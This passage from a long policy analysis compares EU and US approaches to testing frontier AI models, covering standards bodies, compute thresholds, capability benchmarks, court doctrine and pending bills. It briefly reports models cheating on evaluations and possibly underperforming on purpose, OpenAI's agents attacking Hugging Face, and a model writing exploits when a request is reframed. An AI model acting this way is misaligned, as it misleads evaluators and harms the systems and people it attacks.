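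The chairs decided what went into the text, so a company couldn't gain control of a draft by sending more volunteers, as it might in a standards committee. But developers also got separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that the workshops gave the companies privileged access, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to discuss the text. The workshops had a reasonable purpose, since the chairs needed to know what developers could do. The Commission could have addressed the complaint by publishing full records of the workshops.

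Some members of Parliament who had negotiated the act also objected. They wrote to the Commission in March 2025 that the third draft of the code made it voluntary to assess certain risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy, and so narrowed a law Parliament had already passed. Publishers and artists' groups thought the copyright chapter was too weak. Meta complained that the code went beyond the act.

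The final safety and security chapter requires developers to examine four dangers in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. A developer sets risk levels in advance, tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

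About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the beginning of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers had signed. A company that refuses is still subject to the act and must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

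Just over a year later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the September accord for the White House. The accord also calls for outside evaluators. Meta's legal objections to the European code may have been sincere, but the accord had an obvious attraction for the company because no regulator would enforce it.

A signatory of the code gets less legal protection than a company that follows a harmonised standard. The omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of compliance. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which would have required a vote by member states. The Commission now publishes its own assessment of a code after considering the opinion of the AI Board, where member states are represented. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so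 the code will probably remain the main guide for some time.

### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

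The omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over many AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. It can therefore examine both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT, the product built on them. For these systems, officials can:

- enter offices and copy records
- order a company to explain how a system works
- make a company's promises legally binding
- impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue

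The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, including their names and any penalties. It can also recover its costs from companies that have broken the rules. The omnibus requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. In this respect it is like an American authorization, which creates an expectation of money but doesn't provide it.

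There is little sign yet of how the AI Office will use these powers. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that the AI Board discussed enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on September 17. No developer of a general-purpose model seems to have been fined yet, which isn't surprising after four months. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took two years from opening a case against X to fining it in December 2025. A frontier model could be obsolete before a similar case ended, though the AI Office could demand information or order changes sooner.

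### Are private committees making law?

Critics of harmonised standards argue that the EU has let private bodies make law. When JTC 21 explains how to judge whether a risk is acceptable, its unelected members help decide how much danger people must tolerate. The Court of Justice limited this kind of delegation in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), holding that a European institution couldn't give private bodies wide discretion over policy.

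The Commission responds that the standards are voluntary and that it checks each one before giving it legal effect. But it also told the Ombudsman that it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the law and the proper procedure. This gives the committee wide discretion, because several very different standards could fit the act's vague wording.

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) began when the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth center cracked because the crushed stone underneath contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice said it could. A private body had written the standard, but it was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised the process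 and published a reference to it.

This makes it harder to dismiss a standard as a private document and gives the Commission more responsibility for what the committee writes. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had since issued new guidance for its officials, strengthened its oversight of the drafting, and moved references to the legislative part of the Official Journal.

Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, partly because the standards bodies earn money by selling copies. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because people need to be able to know the law.

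The court did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to put them online. The Commission also reads the ruling as covering a standard only once its reference is in the Official Journal. By then the period for changing the text is over. The German standards body, DIN, normally lets registered users read drafts online for free, but when it invited comments on the draft of EN 18286 in early 2026, a copy cost at least €149.80 (DIN, 2026).

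The minutes and membership lists are even harder to get. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public could see them. The Commission thinks disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This argument is fairly weak when applied to membership lists, because they aren't sold.

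The secrecy makes it difficult to establish whether industry has a majority among JTC 21's experts. The Commission at first acknowledged that it did, but later told the Ombudsman that, in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public bodies, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both statements could be true if many of the independents are consultants who work for companies, but outsiders can't check.

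The inquiry ended on November 25, 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission doesn't have to follow this advice, but it could make publishing minutes and affiliations a condition of its drafting grants.

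### What Europe and the United States each do better

EU law requires the developer of a powerful model to evaluate it, even if the developer dislikes the current officials, and the AI Office can examine the model without the developer's permission. In the United States, a company can refuse the Center's tests, and a new commerce secretary could end them.

Companies also get clearer procedures in Europe than in the United States. For example, the AI Office would have to show OpenAI its preliminary findings and let the company respond before deciding that ChatGPT had broken the rules. OpenAI could then challenge that decision in court. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate privately with the Commerce Department after its models were suspended in June 2026.

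The American system works better when speed or classified knowledge matters. The Center can test models without waiting for a committee to finish a standard, and it can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. The AI Office would have trouble getting similar knowledge, because national security in the EU is mainly the responsibility of member states, each with its own intelligence services.

Most of the leading developers are also under US jurisdiction. The June suspension cut off Anthropic's European users too, and the AI Office had no power to restore their access. European officials can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but they can't make an American company offer it there.

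Because the EU's AI law depends on technical standards, late standards also helped to postpone duties that protect job applicants and patients. In the United States, late documents from NIST do not stop a federal law from taking effect, because no federal testing requirement for frontier models depends on them. Congress could avoid such delays by putting a few basic tests in the law itself and letting them apply until a committee had written better ones.

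## Why testing requirements are hard to agree and to write into law

To write tests into law, legislators would have to settle many details. Suppose Congress wanted to stop AI models from helping people make nerve agents. The law might require developers to let an approved laboratory test any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train before they released it. The laboratory would compare how well chemistry graduates with the model and chemistry graduates with only the internet did on a simulated version of the task. It would get the model without its safeguards and have six weeks to find the best way of using it. If the graduates with the model completed at least a fifth more of the steps, the developer could sell it only to approved customers until a second laboratory had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

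The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has described a similar experiment for biological weapons, so the test is realistic. But almost every phrase in the requirement involves a separate decision, and no single institution is well placed to make them all.

### Who should decide each part

| Choice | Who is best placed to make it | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Congress, with a starting threshold that an agency can update | The next president can cancel a threshold that exists only in an executive order; developers could draw the line just above their own models |
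| Which dangers | Congress | Agencies concentrate on the dangers they know best, as with the June 2026 order, which covers cyberattacks but not biology |
| Which test | NIST and the Center, with outside scientists | Legislators could fix a test that soon becomes too easy; a developer could pick one that is unlikely to reveal a problem |
| Who runs it | Congress for the rules on independence, an agency for approving testers | Developers can hire lenient testers |
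| How much effort testers make | An agency, after hearing from developers | A developer can get a reassuring result by not trying very hard |
| What result counts | Congress for the level of risk, an agency for the matching score | Officials who choose the pass mark after seeing the result can reach any conclusion they like |
| What happens next | Congress, with a right of appeal to the courts | Officials improvise, as Commerce did when it made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 |

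Deciding what test result is acceptable is probably the hardest choice to divide between legislators and technical experts. NIST's chemists could estimate how much closer someone would get to a chemical weapon by completing a fifth more of the steps, but whether that added risk is tolerable is a political question. Legislators may still want to leave the limit to the chemists, because anyone who set it would be openly accepting some risk of a chemical attack.

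It is easy to overlook how much effort it takes to find out what a determined user could get from a model. Researchers call this work elicitation. They try different instructions, give the model tools and more computing time, and sometimes train it further on the task. A law that required a test but left out elicitation would reward developers for putting little effort into testing.

Courts have a smaller part. Judges can decide whether an agency exceeded its powers or treated a company unfairly, but they can't design a chemistry experiment.

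### Choosing models by computing power

The 2023 executive order and California's 2025 law, SB 53, both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. According to the National Law Review, a developer that trains a model above this level must publish a report under the California law when it releases the model. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

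Developers can estimate the number of operations with a common approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations if it uses a trillion parameters for each token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward this total. If the model used only 100 billion parameters for each token, training it would take a tenth as many operations, well below the threshold.

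California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, how simple it is to determine this, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold based on computing power meets the first two criteria very well. In 2023 it also seemed to pick out the right models, since no publicly known model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations.

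A training threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer reliably identifies frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore couldn't verify which models exceeded the threshold, and their overestimates often made the law appear to cover more models than it did.

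According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. It can therefore be fairly compared with California's threshold, which also counts later training. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶.

One model above the training-compute threshold is enough to make Anthropic a "frontier developer" in California, so the company probably can't escape the law altogether. But the law requires a release report only for models that are themselves above the threshold. An efficiently trained model could therefore be among the best in the world and be released without the law requiring a report.

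Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, explained the company's position the same day, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible, but the added burden on Anthropic would be fairly small because the EU already uses 10²⁵ for its own rules on powerful models.

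A lower computing threshold would also go out of date. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a threshold ten times lower would last only about two years longer, and it would cover more harmless models in the meantime. But a high threshold could miss dangerous models. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that this might require another law.

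Whether a developer must report an incident depends on both which models the law covers and which incidents it counts. California decided that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Anthropic doesn't know how much computing other developers use. The definition of a reportable incident may have mattered more. Under SB 53, losing control of a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury, and a lower computing threshold wouldn't change that.

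### Choosing models by what they can do

More efficient training doesn't undermine a capability threshold, because the threshold depends on what a model can do and not on how the developer trained it. The main drawback is that nobody can test a model until it exists, so a developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before learning that the government wants to examine the model.

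The June 2026 order relies on a classified cyber benchmark that the NSA controls, so a developer has to ask whether its system qualifies. If the test were public, the developer could at least try it on partly trained versions to see how close they were to qualifying. The think tank IAPS noted that the order leaves open how officials will decide which systems qualify. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers prepare for the classified process and consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. A company can easily plan for the 30 days, but to prepare for a test it can't see, it mostly has to run public hacking tests and guess.

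A developer that wanted to avoid coverage could train a model to do badly on known test questions while leaving its dangerous skills mostly intact. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder.

But people outside the government cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible. If the NSA set it too high, dangerous models would pass unnoticed, perhaps until somebody used one in an attack, and if it set it too low, companies would go through needless reviews. Officials could also change the threshold between one company's model and the next, and neither company could prove it.

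The government could solve much of this by publishing the capability level that triggers review and keeping only the test's contents secret. For instance, it might announce that the review covers any model that can break into a defended company network without human help, but not disclose how it built the test networks.

Another measure, suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in November 2026, is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The usual score is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same score as *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

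Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits voluntarily, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Legislators could also use perplexity to decide which models to test, but it doesn't measure what a model learns later. Kaplan pointed out that loss, from which perplexity is calculated, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

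Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover argued in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would seem less capable than it was. They still thought perplexity limits would be better than nothing.

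The table compares these measures using California's criteria, along with how well each one identifies dangerous models.

| Measure | Can a developer know it before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How closely does it follow danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Yes | Only with the developer's records | Loosely, and less so as training becomes more efficient |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly | Only with access to the pretrained model and an agreed set of texts | Loosely, because it misses later training |
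| Public capability test | No | Yes, with access to the model | Fairly closely, until developers train for the test |
| Classified capability test | No | No | Perhaps closely, but only officials can tell |
| Revenue or research spending | Yes | Mostly, from audited accounts | Hardly at all |

Two measures together would probably work better than any one alone. With a low computing threshold, developers could know early that a model has to take a short test, and the result could determine whether it needs a long one. Many weak models would have to take the short test, but it could be cheap and automatic.

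### Eighteen months at the current pace

Even a good threshold can be out of date by the time a rule takes effect. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

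In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. If that continued, the horizon would grow over a delay of *m* months by a factor of

2^(*m* / 3.6)

An 18-month delay spans five doublings, a factor of 32. A delay of that length is realistic, since the EU postponed its rules for hiring software by 16 months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised figures, METR estimated a doubling every seven months until it replaced that estimate in early 2026. The table shows how much the increase during a delay depends on the pace of doubling.

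| Delay before the rule applies | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 10.8 times |
| 36 months | 1,024 times | 35 times |

The best public models in METR's November update had time horizons of up to 27 hours. A 32-fold increase would bring that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If Congress passed a law now that tested models on 27-hour programming tasks, the best models would fail about half the time. If the pace held, nearly every new frontier model would pass easily by the time the law took effect, and the test would no longer identify which of them needed more attention.

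The calculation doesn't mean that models would be 32 times as capable or as dangerous. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better. A small improvement in a score might make a large practical difference, or almost none. If a model could make scientific breakthroughs even occasionally, for example, that would change a great deal, and a higher success rate would add much less.

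Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are likely to become outdated faster than tests of its knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. Models' knowledge of how to handle a dangerous chemical in a real laboratory may improve more slowly.

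The pace could also change. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of developers' computing. That slowdown hadn't arrived by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, equivalent to about tenfold growth a year.

Some tests would stay useful anyway. If a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent is dangerous today, it will be just as dangerous in 18 months, however much better the newest models are. The test would still be accurate, but it would show that almost every frontier model has this ability. A regulator could then stop paying to run it on frontier models and test their safeguards instead, while still using it to clear weaker models quickly.

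### Tests that wear out

A delay also gives people time to find faults in a test. In a 2025 call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy used "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model, including the conditions, tasks and grading. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

METR's time horizon measure is a recent example of a test becoming too easy for newer models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about one hour. But a model with a 27-hour horizon should succeed on well over half of the eight-hour tasks, so the original set could show little more than that the model was good at nearly everything in it.

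METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones. It then estimated a much faster rate of progress. Newer models probably account for some of the increase, but the choice of tasks evidently matters too. If a law had applied to any model with a METR time horizon above ten hours, METR could have changed which models the law covered by updating its tasks, without any official's approval.

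MMLU is an older benchmark that tests academic and professional knowledge with multiple-choice questions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93 percent without cheating. Companies have mostly stopped reporting the score. If a 2020 law had required extra checks for any model scoring above 80 percent, it would have covered no models at first and almost every serious chatbot a few years later.

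Replacing outdated tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists do every task, to measure how long it takes, would require at least 3,200 hours of work and cost more than $1 million. That is a tenth of the Center's annual ceiling of $10 million, and it excludes the cost of designing the tasks and running a model on them. If next year's tasks had to be ten times as long, measuring them the same way would cost the full $10 million.

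Models can also distort their own test results. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used an AI system to read the model's reasoning during tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this revealed many cases of cheating, which would have made the model look more capable than it was if they had been counted as successes. The review also helped METR judge that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, which would have made it look less capable.

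METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. A legal testing requirement would need to cover such answers too, with a penalty for false ones. Otherwise a company could comply without giving testers the information they need to interpret the results.

The wording of a request can affect a test's result as much as the choice of task. When the Center tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when testers simply assigned it an exploit to write. The same model would have looked fairly safe or not safe at all, depending on which test a law named.

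### What the courts require

Congress could leave the tests and thresholds to an agency, which can update them faster. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would normally require the agency to publish a proposal, invite public comments, respond to the important ones, explain its final decision, and wait at least 30 days before the rule took effect. This process often takes more than a year. An agency can skip the comments in an emergency or for rules on military or foreign affairs, but judges generally read these exceptions narrowly.

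In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency must amend a rule through the same procedure it used to issue it. An agency that had set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations through notice and comment would have to repeat that process to lower it to 10²⁵.

A classified threshold is hard to reconcile with this process. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington objected that the Environmental Protection Agency had based pollution limits for cement plants partly on test results it hadn't disclosed in time for the industry to respond. AI companies could object similarly to a binding rule based on secret cyber tests.

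They might also rely on *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), in which the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters because they lacked fair notice of what the rules prohibited. The government could answer that national security requires some secrecy, an argument to which courts often give considerable weight. The June order mostly avoids the issue by keeping the review voluntary, but Congress would have to address it if it made the review compulsory.

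*Loper Bright* (2024) matters most when a statute is vague. For 40 years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if the reading was reasonable. Suppose Congress required tests for models that pose "a serious risk to public safety", and Commerce decided that the phrase covered every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under *Chevron*, that decision would have had a good chance of surviving a lawsuit. Now a judge may find the agency's expertise persuasive but doesn't have to accept its conclusion.

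The Supreme Court still lets Congress expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details, and judges must respect that choice. They then check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave good reasons. A law covering "models that the secretary determines, by regulation and after testing, could give substantial help with a chemical attack" would therefore be much safer in court than one covering "dangerous models".

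In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Stopping the release of a leading AI model could well be such a decision. If Congress wants an agency to have that power, it should grant the power explicitly rather than rely on a general duty to protect the public.

Delegating authority clearly is good legal drafting, but it can make a bill harder to pass. Legislators who disagree can often agree on a vague phrase, each expecting it to mean something different later. They find it much harder to vote for a bill that openly lets an official block a product.

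### Keeping a rule up to date

A detailed statute gives companies the most certainty because it survives a change of president and leaves judges little to interpret. But only the legislature can correct it, and California's experience with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations shows how quickly a number can become outdated. It is safest to put detail in the parts of a statute that change slowly, such as which dangers matter, how independent the testers must be, and what officials may do after a bad test result.

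California has tried several ways of letting officials update a threshold. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a 2024 bill, would have had a state agency set new thresholds by January 2027 and revise them every year. If the agency missed the first deadline, the statute's definition would have stayed in force. This was sensible because a delay by the agency couldn't have left the law without a threshold.

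Eight of California's members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, partly because it would have required companies to follow testing guidance that didn't yet exist. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models.

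An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and told the Department of Technology to send them annual recommendations instead. After Anthropic's disclosure, the department can recommend lowering the training compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, but it can't change the threshold itself.

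OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November Governor Newsom's office went further, recommending that the state set baseline standards, require independent tests throughout training, development and release, and be able to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency (summarized in Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

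These are still proposals, and they would require state officials to do work that the federal Center already struggles to staff. Delegation helps only if the agency has enough experts to use the power. It also leaves the threshold open to political pressure, because an administration could weaken the rule to protect a favored company without asking the legislature. Congress could make this harder by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each change.

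Lawmakers can also refer to outside standards, which saves the agency from writing its own. But a federal rule that incorporates a private standard normally covers only the edition the agency approved, so if the committee improves its test, the rule still requires the old one until the agency amends it. The agency also can't leave the final decision to the committee. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helped run, partly because the company only advised and the government made the final decisions.

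California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026, creates a framework for independent verification organizations to assess models. These organizations could update their tests without waiting for a new law, but they may be lenient with the developers that pay them.

Expiry dates would make legislators review a rule, which suits AI because any rule written now is partly a guess. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench bad policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. A law that expired after three years could start with modest tests and require companies to report the results, which would give legislators better evidence for the next version.

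Congress might not renew a testing requirement before it expires. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks, lapsed on September 30, 2025, despite support from both parties. Congress revived it in November, in the law that ended the government shutdown. If a testing requirement lapsed in the same way, a developer could release an untested model during the gap.

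Congress could reduce this risk by letting only the threshold expire and keeping the duty to test. Companies would have a reason to delay the agency's update to the threshold if the law fell back on a weaker rule, but they would probably lobby the agency to finish on time if it fell back on a stricter one, such as testing every model above 10²⁴ operations.

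## What bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress have proposed giving the Center its own legal basis, and some also want to let the Commerce Department keep dangerous models off the market. None of their bills has become law. Any bill still unfinished when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### A statute for the Center, with voluntary standards

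The most modest bills would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the Center, but companies could still refuse to work with it. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, sponsored S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would give NIST 90 days to establish the Center, which would assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information".

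The Center would also help write consensus standards for testing, and NIST would have to consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups every quarter. Within a year, NIST and the Energy Department would start a joint testing program, which could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. Where practical, they would design some tests that need a lot of computing and others that need little, which would suit a Center that lacks the resources to run every test at full length.

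The Young–Cantwell bill would let a company decide which of the information it supplied was confidential. Only the company and the Center could see that information, although NIST could share combined data that didn't identify anyone. This might encourage developers to share more. But if a company's confidential records contained evidence that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the Center might be unable to show those records to the NSA or the Energy Department.

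The House Science Committee's bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the Center clearer testing duties. The June 16 text, which predates the committee's vote, would require the director to set up voluntary testing agreements covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to evaluate both American models and those of foreign adversaries.

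The director would get a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. This would improve the Center's position, since the June 2026 order doesn't require the NSA director to consult Commerce about the threshold for covered models.

The bill would let the commerce secretary hire technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000 a year. But it allows "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", and the same subsection also covers hiring the Center's ordinary staff. Read literally, the limit would cap the whole Center at 15 employees. The drafters probably meant 15 experts on special pay, because the $20 million a year that the bill authorizes would cover about 42 posts. Changing "subsection" to "paragraph" would make that clear. Even then,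 only about a third of the Center's staff could receive the higher pay.

Under the bill, the secretary "may" also study whether to move the Center elsewhere in Commerce or make it a separate agency, and what further powers and money it should have. NIST is not a regulator, so a Center that could punish companies would fit awkwardly inside it. The study could therefore be a first step toward a stronger Center, but the secretary is not required to conduct it.

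The director could still choose whether to publish an evaluation, so the administration could keep results private, as it reportedly did in June. No federal or state agency could use information that a developer gave the Center to regulate the developer's related activities. For example, if a company told the Center that its filter for bioweapons questions often failed, a state regulator couldn't act on that disclosure. Companies would probably speak more freely, but the officials who knew most about a problem couldn't require anyone to fix it.

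The section would expire after five years. Unless Congress renewed it, the Center would again depend on whoever ran the Commerce Department.

### The fight over state laws

Developers and the White House have also wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, but Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

An early attempt to block state AI laws failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress, issuing an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

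On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The administration has also pressured individual states. A frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia still ousted a sitting state senator and will join that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

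### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding some state laws in exchange for federal duties. Their draft bill, released on June 4, would have preempted those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also reused the Young–Cantwell text on the Center, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

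The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a bill that would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Under the bill, private verifiers licensed by the Center would have audited developers, which would have faced penalties of $1 million per violation.

Auditors under the September accord check only whether a company's controls work as intended. The verifiers would also have judged whether the controls were good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* defines controls as good enough if they make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

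That test is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model had a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause $100 billion of damage. The expected loss would be $10 million a year, and almost any popular model is worth more than that to its users. A verifier who applied the definition mechanically would approve nearly everything, while one who gave extra weight to disasters might not. By choosing between these approaches, private verifiers would in effect decide how much danger the public should accept.

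The draft was stronger on accidents than California's law, because it counted any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California's law generally requires death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have qualified under the draft if the models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

The preemption clause covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper thought it could displace the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois, which deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. Presumably, a state could still have required hospitals to check a chatbot before using it with patients, but could not have required the chatbot's developer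 to publish a safety plan.

Industry and safety groups objected to different parts of the draft. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The lawyer Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that the preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

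Bullock's argument is persuasive because states would have lost their powers automatically, while the federal protections depended on the Center licensing competent verifiers. If the Center had been slow, developers could have spent much of the three years under neither set of rules.

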